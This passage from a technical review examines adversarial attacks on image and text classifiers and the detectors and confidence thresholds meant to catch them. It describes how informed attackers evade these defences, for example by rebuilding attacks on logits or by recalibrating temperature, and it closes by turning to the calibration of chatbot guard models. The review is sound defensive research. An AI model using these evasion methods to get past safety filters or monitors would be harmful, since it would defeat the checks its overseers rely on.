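An AUROC of 9% is far worse than guessing, since it means that wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones. The exact figure deserves little weight because the ordinary networks probably gave few right answers under PGD, given that a stronger combination of attacks reduced their accuracy to zero. Under Squares, however, the same ordinary network's confidence could still separate most errors from right answers.

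Grabinski and colleagues attribute the difference between the attacks to training, arguing that adversarially trained networks overfit to gradient attacks. That cannot explain the difference in ordinary networks, which were trained on neither attack. The stopping rule offers a simpler explanation. Squares stops as soon as the predicted class changes, which leaves the image near the boundary, where confidence is low. PGD uses its full budget and pushes the image further past the boundary.

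Their claim that adversarially trained networks are no better than ordinary ones against unfamiliar attacks also depends on which answers are compared. When they compared right answers on clean images with wrong answers on attacked images, averaged over all the networks, ordinary networks did almost as well under Squares. In the table, where the right and wrong answers come from the same attacked images, the adversarially trained networks did clearly better.

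Adversarially trained networks were also consistently less confident when wrong than ordinary ones. It is harder to establish that they are better calibrated. Grabinski and colleagues report an average calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. The first figure is hard to accept, because most of the ordinary networks are about 95% accurate, and a network with that accuracy would have a calibration error of only 0.05 even if it gave every answer a confidence of 1. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

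A likely reason for the lower confidence is that the network keeps making mistakes throughout adversarial training. If each training step brings new attacked images that the network gets wrong, large logits continue to raise the loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss for a wrong answer is 0.73 at a confidence of 0.52 and 6.9 at a confidence of 0.999.

The gain comes with lower accuracy on clean photographs. The adversarially trained wide network in the table classified 89.7% of them correctly, compared with 95.1% for its ordinary counterpart.

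PGD and Squares, like the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, are designed to change the label, and the resulting confidence is a by-product of how far they go. Results from such attacks show how scores behave under a particular attack at a particular setting, but not how well a network's confidence would hold up against an attacker who knows about a threshold and includes the score in the objective.

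Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) address that case in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the scores, −Σ F ln F, where F is a class's score and the sum is over all classes. The entropy is 0.69 for scores of 0.52 and 0.48, and 0.008 for scores of 0.999 and 0.001. For each image, they ask how far an attacker can lower or raise the entropy with an alteration of limited size. An attacker might lower it to get a doubtful input accepted, or raise it on many inputs to overwhelm the people who review uncertain cases.

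They argue that adversarial training narrows this range because it makes the network's outputs less confident than the true class probabilities warrant. They support this with tests of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and conclude that adversarial training needs no addition to protect uncertainty estimates.

A narrow range limits how far an attacker can move the confidence on a single image, but a threshold may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an attacker can move right answers only between confidences of 0.60 and 0.80, and wrong ones only between 0.50 and 0.75. The attacker can lower every right answer to 0.60 and raise every wrong one to 0.75, so that all the wrong answers score higher than the right ones.

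Adversarial training may also do little against attacks that lower confidence without changing the label. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that it mainly corrects confident wrong answers and neglects right answers with too little confidence. The paper gives the example of an altered input that a well-trained network still classified correctly, but with a confidence of 2.3%. A top score that low requires at least 44 classes, and it means that the network spread the other 97.7% over wrong answers.

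## Tests of detectors that read the output scores

Rejecting inputs with low confidence works well against attackers who do not expect it. As Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, attacks that stop at around 50% confidence stand out from clean images, and checking for them takes almost no extra computation. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test.

### Thresholds on low confidence

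Hendrycks and Gimpel tried such an attack on their own softmax detector. The detector measures how far a network's ten scores are from being equal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals ln 10 minus the entropy of the scores. The divergence is 0 when all ten scores are equal, 1.61 when two classes each have 0.5, and 2.22 when one class has 0.99 and the other nine share the rest equally.

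They then ran a search of up to 1,000 steps for altered CIFAR-10 photographs that the network misclassified and whose divergence lay within a set distance of the average for clean images.

| Allowed distance from the clean average | Success rate | Average Euclidean change | Largest change to a colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.43 | 0.081 |
| 1 standard deviation | 83% | 1.38 | 0.103 |
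| 1/2 standard deviation | 63% | 1.08 | 0.101 |
| 1/4 standard deviation | 70% | 2.82 | 0.153 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that an attacker who wants typical scores must change the image more visibly. If the change is spread evenly over a photograph's 3,072 colour values, it rises from about 2 brightness levels out of 255 per value to between 5 and 13.

Part of this effect probably comes from the search itself. Any image that meets the tightest limit also meets the looser ones, so on the same photographs a perfect search could not succeed more often at a quarter of a standard deviation than at a half. Hendrycks and Gimpel enforced the limit with a penalty that grows without bound as the divergence nears the edge of the allowed range, which may have hindered the search. An image changing from a confident "cat" to a confident "dog" has to cross the decision boundary, where the divergence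 is at most 1.61. If the allowed range starts above that, the penalty blocks the way and the search has to jump across. An attack that only requires the wrong class to lead by a chosen margin at the end, like the one Carlini and Wagner published in 2016, avoids this problem.

Attackers could already bypass the softmax detector, so Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested combining several detectors. To evade all of them, an attacker would have to make a conspicuous change. Another of their detectors compresses a digit image into ten numbers, with the classifier's logits as an additional input, and then reconstructs the image. Reconstructions of attacked digits are less accurate than those of clean ones, and the detector used this difference to reach an AUROC of 96.2%. However, no attack in that test tried to keep the reconstruction accurate.

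A rule based on the scores can also back up a different kind of detector. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, trained a detector to recognise unusual patterns of active units in a late layer of the classifier. As a second check, they rejected an input if its second-highest score was more than a quarter of its highest, or more than half on ImageNet. Dividing one softmax score by another cancels the denominator:

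$$\frac{F_2}{F_1} = \frac{e^{z_2}}{e^{z_1}} = e^{-m}$$

F₁ and F₂ are the two highest scores, z₁ and z₂ are their logits, and m is the margin. The rule is therefore a threshold on the margin, regardless of the number of classes. It rejects inputs with margins below ln 4 (about 1.39) on CIFAR-10 and below ln 2 (about 0.69) on ImageNet.

Lu and colleagues tested this rule on attacks designed to fool both the classifier and SafetyNet's main detector, and on attacks aimed at a rival detector, a small neural network attached to the classifier. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

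| Images | Mean confidence, attacks on SafetyNet | Rejected by the ratio rule | Mean confidence, attacks on the rival | Rejected by the ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.45% | 7.22% | 95.45% | 7.22% |
| L0 attack | 73.95% | 43.58% | 95.71% | 3.98% |
| L2 attack | 69.36% | 53.96% | 96.68% | 5.50% |
| Fast gradient sign | 74.73% | 45.46% | 79.21% | 37.73% |
| DeepFool | 73.71% | 63.22% | 73.72% | 63.22% |

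The ratio rule rejected 44% to 63% of the attacks on SafetyNet. But it rejected only 3.98% of the L0 attacks and 5.50% of the L2 attacks on the rival, a smaller share than the 7.22% of clean images it rejected. These attacks also had higher average confidence than clean images.

Low confidence in this test was therefore a side effect of evading SafetyNet's main detector, not a general property of attacked images. Lu and colleagues explain that the more confident a wrong answer is, the more abnormal its activation pattern tends to be, and the more easily this detector catches it. An attack that evades the detector usually produces a low-confidence answer, which the ratio rule can reject. Evading the rival detector does not require low confidence.

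The attacks took account of the classifier and the main detector but not the ratio rule, so the rejection rates apply to an attacker who does not know about the rule. The main detector may also have been easier to evade than the results suggest. It gives an attacker almost no gradient to follow, which Lu and colleagues considered a strength. Defensive distillation also deprived attackers of useful gradients, which stopped their search but did not remove the adversarial examples. Lu and colleagues smoothed the detector to restore its gradients in a related task, distinguishing photographs of real scenes from fakes. The attacks still mostly failed, but Lu and colleagues noted that a smoothed detector can be a very poor approximation of the original.

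The DeepFool results are nearly identical for the two detectors, so Lu and colleagues probably used the same images for both. DeepFool aims for the decision boundary and stops soon after crossing it, but it does not reliably produce nearly equal scores. On CIFAR-10, its images had a mean confidence of 74%, and the second-highest score averaged only 36% of the highest. The ImageNet images were much closer to ties, with the second-highest score averaging 77% of the highest, and the ratio rule rejected 95.5% of them.

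Adding the ratio rule to SafetyNet's main detector still helped. On CIFAR-10, the share of attacks that were both misclassified and undetected fell from 7–22% to 3–10%. For the rival detector under the L2 attack, this share fell only from 12.3% to 11.6%.

### Thresholds on large logits

A low-confidence rule misses attacks that go far past the boundary, but these often produce abnormally large logits. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, therefore set an upper limit on the winning logit for each class:

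$$\text{limit} = Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

The limit for a class comes from the winning logits of all its correctly classified training images. A quarter of these logits lie below Q₁ and three quarters lie below Q₃. The limit is Q₃ plus k times the interquartile range, Q₃ − Q₁. If Q₁ is 10, Q₃ is 14 and k is 3, the limit is 14 + 3 × 4 = 26. A few extreme values barely affect the quartiles, and the method makes no assumption about how the logits are distributed.

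The table shows how often genuine images exceeded the limit. The last column gives the measure of effectiveness that Ozbulak and colleagues used.

| Network and images | False alarms, k = 1.5 | False alarms, k = 3 | Smallest k with no false alarms | Share of logit range above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.1% | 0% | 2.2 | 26% |
| Extended LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% | 0.07% | 4.9 | 68% |
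| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.1% | 0.03% | 4.6 | 75% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.7% | 0.009% | 3.9 | 79% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 1.2% | 0.07% | 4.9 | 89% |

False alarms are rare, but Ozbulak and colleagues chose the smallest k using both the training and test images, so new genuine images could still exceed the limit.

For each class, the last column shows how much of the range from zero to the highest adversarial logit lies above the limit. The paper describes this share as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but it is not a detection rate. To find the highest logit, Ozbulak and colleagues made 500 adversarial examples for each class using two attacks. If the highest logit is 104 and the limit is 26, the share is 75%, but the detector misses every attack that stops at a logit of 20. Running the attacks for longer would raise the highest logit and therefore the share,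 without improving the detector.

The limit can catch an attack that holds its score near 0.6 by raising the logits of two classes together, if those logits exceed the limit. It misses minimal adversarial examples with ordinary-sized logits and any attack designed to keep its logits below the limit. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker can do this easily, and they propose the method only as a first check that takes little computation.

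A defender could set both a maximum logit and a minimum confidence, but most genuine images meet both limits, and an attacker can aim for scores that do too. With the maximum logit of 26 given above, an image that gives a wrong class a logit of 14 and the runner-up a logit of 8 would pass both checks, with a confidence of 0.998.

A logit limit set on one network can also be useless on another. If defensive distillation makes every logit 83 times larger, the quartiles of 10 and 14 become 830 and 1,162, and nearly every genuine image exceeds the old limit of 26. Conversely, a limit of 2,158 set on the distilled network would catch only the most extreme attacks on the ordinary one. Recalculating the limit for each network solves this, because the quartiles grow by the same factor as the logits. Ozbulak and colleagues did not test distilled networks, but they found very different logit distributions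 in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on the same images.

A logit limit set on an ordinary network therefore raises false alarms when applied to a distilled one. A confidence threshold reused in the same way misses attacks, because the low-confidence band is narrower in the distilled network. SafetyNet's minimum margin of 1.39 would correspond to only 0.017 on the ordinary network's scale.

### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

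Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. One of the ten used the softmax scores, but none was SafetyNet or a plain confidence threshold. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its type but not its parameters. The attacker who knew everything evaded all ten detectors, and six were much less effective than believed even against the attacker who did not know about them.

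The table gives results for four of the detectors. The change is the average Euclidean distance between the original and attacked images.

| Detector | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images | Detects 98.5% on digits | Always succeeds on digits, with a 10% larger change |
| Network attached to inner layers | Detects 81% on photographs, with 28% false alarms | Evades it with a 34% larger change |
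| Density of last-layer activity | Works on digits but not on photographs | Evades it on digits, with the change rising from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Variation in scores under dropout | Detects 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | Succeeds 98% of the time, with the change rising from 2.05 to 3.68 on digits |

Only the dropout detector uses the softmax scores. Like Papernot and McDaniel's 2017 defence, it runs the network many times with random units switched off, but it measures the variance of the softmax scores instead of the logits. It rejects the image if the total variance is above a threshold. The idea is that switching off units often changes the label of an attacked image but not that of a genuine one.

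Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The attack failed because it relied on softmax scores, a problem they had also found in their 2016 comparison of objective functions. When they rebuilt the attack to use the logits, it succeeded 98% of the time. One failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is secure.

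Carlini and Wagner still considered this the only detector of the ten that was "not completely broken". The attack had to find an image that fooled many random versions of the network at once, which is about as hard as finding one that transfers to a separately trained network. On photographs, the attack needed a change about five times larger, though people could not see it.

Carlini and Wagner also examined the best of Hendrycks and Gimpel's detectors, which uses principal component analysis instead of the output scores. The analysis rewrites an image as a set of components, ordered by how much genuine images vary along each one. Attacked images varied unusually in the last components, which gave AUROCs between 92% and 100%. On digits, Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the pixels around the edge, which are almost always black in genuine images but not in attacked ones. An attacker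 could avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, their stronger attack left no detectable difference.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property inherently separates adversarial examples from genuine images. They recommended testing new detectors on more than images of digits, and against strong attacks designed to evade them. They also asked researchers to report how many attacks a detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%, because a detector with 60% accuracy could be useful or useless.

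### Why detection may be nearly as hard as classification

Breaking ten detectors does not prove that other detectors will fail. Tramèr (2021) makes a more general argument in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showing how to turn any robust detector into a robust classifier.

Here a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and if, for every altered version within ε, it either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr builds a classifier from it that works as follows on a possibly altered image x̂:

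1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The original image is then within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds an accepted image. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Within that distance the detector never accepts an image that the classifier mislabels, so the classifier's answer is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

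Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be used to build a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects every input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. This rule also rejects clean images close to a boundary, so the detector may be less accurate on clean images than the classifier.

A confidence threshold is a detector in this sense. If a threshold protected a network against changes of up to 8 brightness levels per colour value, then searching around each rejected image for an image that the network labels confidently would give a classifier robust to changes of up to 4 levels.

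The proof applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, which excludes some ways of measuring stickers and other patches placed on an image. It also covers only detectors that withstand every change within ε, so it does not rule out a detector that catches common attacks by people who don't know the detector is there.

The main limitation is that the search in step 2 would take far too long on a real network. The theorem therefore shows that a robust detector would imply a robust but extremely slow classifier, not that robust detection is impossible. How surprising such a classifier would be depends on whether unlimited computing time makes robust classification easier. Tramèr considers the question open but suspects that unlimited time would not help, because the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy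 on CIFAR-10's training images, and the construction needs no further data.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results on ImageNet implied a classifier with at least 76% accuracy under changes of up to 5 levels, while the best classifier in the comparison had 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers had tested their detectors against fixed attacks, which the detectors could catch, but not against adaptive ones.

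Defences with mathematically guaranteed accuracy fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, one detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% under changes of up to 8 levels, and one classifier had 39% under changes of up to 4. Detectors are still useful to a defender, because they can cover changes twice as large as a classifier can at the same accuracy.

### Training a network to be unsure under attack

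The confidence rules above take a network's scores as they are. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead trained networks to give low confidence to attacked images. At each training step, an attack looks for a change of at most ε per colour value that gives some wrong class the highest possible score. The network then learns to match this target:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)^{10}$$

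Here y is the usual hard label, K is the number of classes, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value. With ten classes, the target score for the correct class is 1 on a clean image, 0.41 when the largest change is a tenth of ε, and 0.101 when it is half of ε. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels, so the network stays confident on those.

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct class high confidence up to distance ε from the original input, but doesn't constrain its confidence beyond that. Stutz and colleagues observed that adversarial examples often appear just outside this distance. They expected a network trained to have low confidence at ε to keep it low farther out, since nothing in its training would raise it again.

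They set a threshold for each of the three networks so that it rejected at most 1% of the clean images it classified correctly. They combined up to seven attacks, most of which maximised the confidence of a wrong class, and kept the most confident wrong answer for each image. The table gives the error rate among images that passed the threshold. The two networks with adversarial training had trained only on the first attack listed for each dataset.

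| Images and attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, attack used in training | 100% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| Digits, larger change per pixel | 100% | 100% | 11.9% |
| Digits, Euclidean limit | 100% | 81.5% | 0.3% |
| House numbers, attack used in training | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| House numbers, larger change per colour value | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
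| House numbers, Euclidean limit | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, attack used in training | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, larger change per colour value | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean limit | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

The first column is the most direct evidence about confidence thresholds on ordinary networks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the thresholds stopped almost none of these attacks.

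Confidence-calibrated training did much better, especially against attacks the network had not trained on. Its error rate on clean CIFAR-10 photographs was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training. But more than half of the attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded.

The true error rates could be higher. On house numbers, the best single run of an attack reached an error rate of 23.6% against the new method, but all 84 runs together reached 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that their network is harder to attack. But if each run finds errors that the others miss, further runs or a better attack would probably find more. They also write that the network's output is almost flat near distance ε, and flat outputs can keep gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples.

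A later paper, *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), compares its own defence with this method and states that the method reliably rejects altered inputs. This claim fits the method's original results on digits better than those on photographs.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) tests the method with new adaptive attacks, which try both to get slightly altered images rejected and to produce confident wrong answers with larger changes. It counts a rejection as an error if the change to the image is small, but not if it is large, because an attacker may only want a system to stop answering. Confidence-calibrated training makes such an attack easy, because its target scores are already almost equal at half of ε.

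The paper's own defence searches a small area around each input and rejects the input if the label changes anywhere in it, rather than using a confidence threshold. Suppose every clean image is at least 0.75ε from a decision boundary and the defence rejects everything within 0.25ε of one. A change of up to 0.5ε then leaves the image at least 0.25ε from the boundary, so the answer stays correct. A change of up to ε can take the image at most 0.25ε past the boundary, where the defence rejects it. The defence is close to Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier, but it uses a quick gradient search instead of an exhaustive one.

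In the paper's tests, this defence clearly beat confidence-calibrated training and adversarially trained networks with a confidence threshold when the total loss included a penalty for rejections. Its advantage was mainly in cases where rejecting an input with a small or moderate change counted as an error.

Logit scale can also affect a detector that checks whether the label changes nearby, even though multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes a label. The detector's search follows the gradient of cross-entropy for the predicted class, which often rounds to zero on a distilled network. The search would then stay where it started and find no change of label, so the detector would accept the input. To work on such a network, the defence would have to base the search on the logits or rescale them first.

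### Evidential outputs

Some recent detectors replace softmax with evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. If e_i is the evidence for class i and there are K classes, the class probabilities p_i and the uncertainty u are

$$p_i = \frac{e_i + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j + 1)$$

With six classes and an evidence of 1 for each, every probability is 1/6 and the uncertainty is 0.5. With an evidence of 100 for each, the probabilities are the same but the uncertainty is 0.01. Evidential outputs can therefore distinguish too little evidence from strong but conflicting evidence, while softmax scores are equal in both cases.

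*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) uses this approach to detect attacks. It makes ten copies of an image with harmless changes, such as flips, blurring and compression. It takes five measurements, including how often the predicted label changes and the average entropy of the softmax scores. An evidential classifier uses these measurements to decide whether the image is clean or has undergone one of five types of attack. A separate network examines the image itself for signs of an attack.

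On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the detector's AUROC was 96.1% for the fast gradient sign method, 94.2% for PGD and 88.3% for geometric changes such as rotation. When Boughdiri and colleagues replaced the evidential classifier with a softmax one, the overall AUROC fell from 92.1% to 85.8%. Both versions use the same five measurements, so this comparison tests the detector's last step, not the confidence of the network that classifies the photographs. They also write that they trained the evidential classifier only on clean images, so it is unclear how it learned to distinguish five types of attack.

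The attacker in these tests has full access to the image classifier, but none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. Boughdiri and colleagues list such adaptive attacks among the remaining risks. They also tested attacks that the system had not trained on. A combination of PGD with rotation and scaling gave an AUROC of 86.5%, and attacks made on other networks gave 88% to 91%. Their comparison with nine other detectors, one of which is also evidential, only lists each method's features.

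Their results therefore correspond to Carlini and Wagner's results for an attacker unaware of the detector. The extra-class detector caught 98.5% of such attacks on digits, but it stopped none once the attacker took it into account.

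## Text classifiers made overconfident on purpose

Defensive distillation changes a network's decisions as well as its confidence, so it is hard to tell how much of its apparent protection comes from confidence alone. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of confidence by training a text classifier once and then changing only its softmax temperature. The logits and predicted labels stayed the same, while the top score moved close to 1 or the scores became nearly equal.

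### One classifier at three temperatures

The classifier was based on the language model DeBERTa and sorted film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes into positive and negative. It labelled 88.96% of unaltered reviews correctly. Raina and colleagues ran four published attacks on it. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug alters characters.

At T = 1, the classifier's average confidence was 97.08% on clean reviews and 86.04% on reviews altered by PWWS. The altered reviews did not produce near-equal scores, probably because the attack changes a whole word at a time and one replacement can move a review well past the decision boundary.

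At a very low temperature, the averages rose to 99.98% and 99.95%, so the gap between clean and attacked reviews shrank from 11 percentage points to 0.03. At a very high temperature, every score approached 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With two classes, the averages were 50.00007% and 50.00004%.

The table gives the classifier's accuracy under each attack. In two of the rows, the attacker changes the temperature before searching.

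| Classifier | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temperature | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Very low temperature | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Very low, attacker recalibrates | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Very high temperature | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Very high, attacker searches for the best temperature | 31.44% | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% |

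Lowering the temperature nearly tripled accuracy under PWWS, from 20.42% to 59.29%, without changing the classifier's decision on any given input. The same adversarial examples still existed, but the attack found fewer of them.

### How the attacks lose their signal

PWWS and TextFooler rank the words of a review by their influence on the classifier's score and start with the most influential. Suppose a review has a margin of 4 for the correct class, which gives a score of 0.982. If removing one word lowers the margin to 3 and the score to 0.953, while removing another lowers the margin only to 3.8 and the score to 0.978, the attack tries the first word before the second.

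Dividing the temperature by 20 raises the three margins to 80, 60 and 76. In 32-bit arithmetic, all three scores then round to exactly 1, so neither word appears to matter.

A very high temperature also hides the differences, but less completely. Dividing the logits by a million gives the full review a score of 0.500001. Just above 0.5, 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so removing the influential word lowers the score by about four steps and removing the other word lowers it by one. The attack can still distinguish the two words but would miss finer differences. This may be why the very high temperature gave much less apparent protection on film reviews.

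Raina and colleagues measured the disruption by comparing how the attacks ranked words at the ordinary and very low temperatures. The average correlation was 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They describe the signal as noisy. With two classes, however, temperature cannot change the rankings in exact arithmetic, so the disagreement probably comes from rounding, as with the gradient attacks on distilled image networks.

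The effect was larger on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. Accuracy under PWWS rose from 42.25% to 88.21% at a very low temperature and to 70.79% at a very high one, compared with 93.75% on unaltered articles.

### Recalibration by the attacker

An attacker with access to the logits can undo the temperature change. Raina and colleagues fitted a new temperature by minimising cross-entropy on held-out reviews, ran the attacks on the recalibrated copy, and then gave the altered reviews to the original classifier.

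This removed 99.9% of the overconfident classifier's apparent gain under PWWS and 97% under DeepWordBug. The recalibrated copy had an average confidence of 90.36% on clean reviews, close to its accuracy of 88.96%.

The same procedure failed on the underconfident classifier. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is harder to find there because it must lie between 0 and 1. In their results, average confidence was still 50.00004% after recalibration, so the fitting hardly worked. When they searched directly for the temperature at which an attack succeeded most often, accuracy under PWWS fell from 25.17% to 20.86%. This search is slower and needs many similar queries, which the operator of an online service might notice.

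### Overconfidence from gradient normalisation

Developers can also produce this overconfidence by accident. Raina and colleagues noticed it when they applied an adversarial training method that Latorre and others published in 2023 for image networks. The method combines the training gradients from several attacked versions of the same inputs. For text, Raina and colleagues attacked the network's word vectors, because searching for real replacement words at every training step would take too long.

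The resulting classifier averaged 99.97% confidence on clean reviews and 99.91% on attacked ones. Its accuracy under the PWWS attack was 61.07%, three times that of the ordinary classifier.

The cause was gradient normalisation, which divides the gradient by its length before each update. When Raina and colleagues left this step out, average confidence on attacked reviews fell to 86.16%. It was also about 86% with gradient clipping, which shortens a gradient only if its length exceeds a limit. Adding normalisation to ordinary training raised confidence on attacked reviews from 86.04% to 99.93%, so the effect did not depend on adversarial training.

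Raina and colleagues do not explain why normalisation has this effect, but the shape of the loss suggests a reason. Once a network classifies a batch of training examples correctly and confidently, the gradient from that batch is tiny and normally changes the network little. Normalisation scales the gradient up to full length, so the batch keeps pushing the logits apart. Barron and colleagues found that a small constant in the training algorithm eventually stops the logits from moving further apart, but only if the gradients become small.

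After recalibration, the overconfident classifier's accuracy under PWWS fell from 61.07% to 23.08%, only slightly above the ordinary classifier's 20.42%. Reviews altered to fool the ordinary classifier lowered the overconfident classifier's accuracy only to 50.00%, so an evaluation that relied on these transferred examples would have missed most of the problem.

The overconfidence can also make the wrong training settings look best. Raina and colleagues varied the number of steps that the training attack takes to alter each text:

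| Attack steps in training | Accuracy under PWWS | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| 5 | 55.53% | 31.08% |
| 7 | 40.06% | 31.21% |

A developer who looked only at the results before recalibration would choose three steps, which gave the least real protection. Results with more steps varied widely between training runs, but the extra steps seem to have improved robustness and reduced the misleading part of the score.

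### Raising the temperature during training

Raina and colleagues also tried to gain real robustness from temperature. They trained classifiers at a high temperature and used them at T = 1, as in defensive distillation but without a teacher. They recalibrated every classifier before attacking it, to exclude gains that came only from larger logits.

Training at T = 200 raised accuracy on film reviews attacked with PWWS from 21.36% to 31.49%, and on those attacked with DeepWordBug from 21.11% to 35.18%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one percentage point. The gain remained after recalibration, though the classifier still got most attacked reviews wrong.

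Raina and colleagues attribute the gain to high-temperature training pushing the logits further apart, so that an attack has to change them by more. This cannot be the whole reason, because larger logits alone do not change which replacements fool a classifier. The remaining gain must come from a change in the decision boundaries or from a weakness in the attacks that recalibration does not correct. Raina and colleagues also suggest that high temperatures may help a classifier generalise.

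The gain was much smaller on several other tasks. On a set of tweets labelled by emotion, training at T = 20 raised accuracy under PWWS only from 11.85% to 12.68%. T = 200 raised it to 16.28%, but accuracy on unaltered tweets fell from 92.72% to 85.67%. On AG News, T = 20 lowered accuracy under PWWS from 43.00% to 37.58%. When Raina and colleagues used only 10,000 training articles, T = 10 raised accuracy under PWWS from 42.08% to 50.42%. High temperatures may therefore help mainly when training data are scarce, but one dataset is little evidence for this.

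They also report that high temperatures improve several kinds of adversarial training. However, for three of the five methods they compared on film reviews, the figures at T = 1 are identical to those for training without gradient normalisation, so those comparisons may reflect normalisation as well as temperature.

### Defensive distillation on text

In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Soll, Hinz and colleagues had earlier tested defensive distillation itself on text. They used a small convolutional network that processes three, four or five neighbouring words at a time. One version was trained on 16,000 news articles to sort them into four categories, and another on 4,000 Amazon film reviews to sort them into good and bad.

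The attack ranks the words of a text by the size of the loss gradient, then goes through them in that order, deleting adverbs and inserting or replacing other words. The new words are synonyms, common misspellings and words that occur in only one class of the training texts.

The table compares networks without distillation with networks distilled at temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| Measure | News, ordinary | News, distilled | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, distilled |
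|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered texts | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Attack success | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Average number of changes | 3.5 | 3.9–4.5 | 14.8 | 17.3–19.3 |
| Success of transferred examples | 36.9% | 32.3–33.7% | 25.0% | 19.9–25.3% |

Distillation lowered the attack's success rate by at most about two percentage points. The attack needed more changes on average, but a few difficult texts account for much of this increase. The median stayed at two changes for news and rose from three to four for film reviews. Soll and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight, but on film reviews it amounted to 24 to 42 additional errors on 400 test texts, which is a large loss for so little protection.

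They suggest that distillation failed because their attack uses gradients only to rank words. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. But Raina and colleagues' results show that extreme confidence can disrupt attacks that rank words, once the scores round to the same number.

The distilled networks may never have become that confident. Soll and colleagues describe training the teacher as usual and raising the temperature only to produce the soft labels. This is closer to Hinton and colleagues' procedure and does not greatly enlarge the logits. They also gave the hard labels a weight of 10% in the student's loss. If the teacher's margin on a review is 5, its score for the correct class at T = 20 is 0.56, and the hard label raises the student's target to 0.61. The student reaches this target with a margin of 8.6. If the teacher had also trained at T = 20 and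 its logits had grown in proportion, the student's margin would be about 100.

Soll and colleagues do not report confidence, so this is an inference. If it is right, their experiment shows that soft labels do little to protect text classifiers, but it barely tests the effect of very large logits.

### Calibration of safety filters

Many chatbots use a guard model, a language model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Its confidence usually comes from a softmax over the logits of just those two words, so the two-class formula applies exactly.

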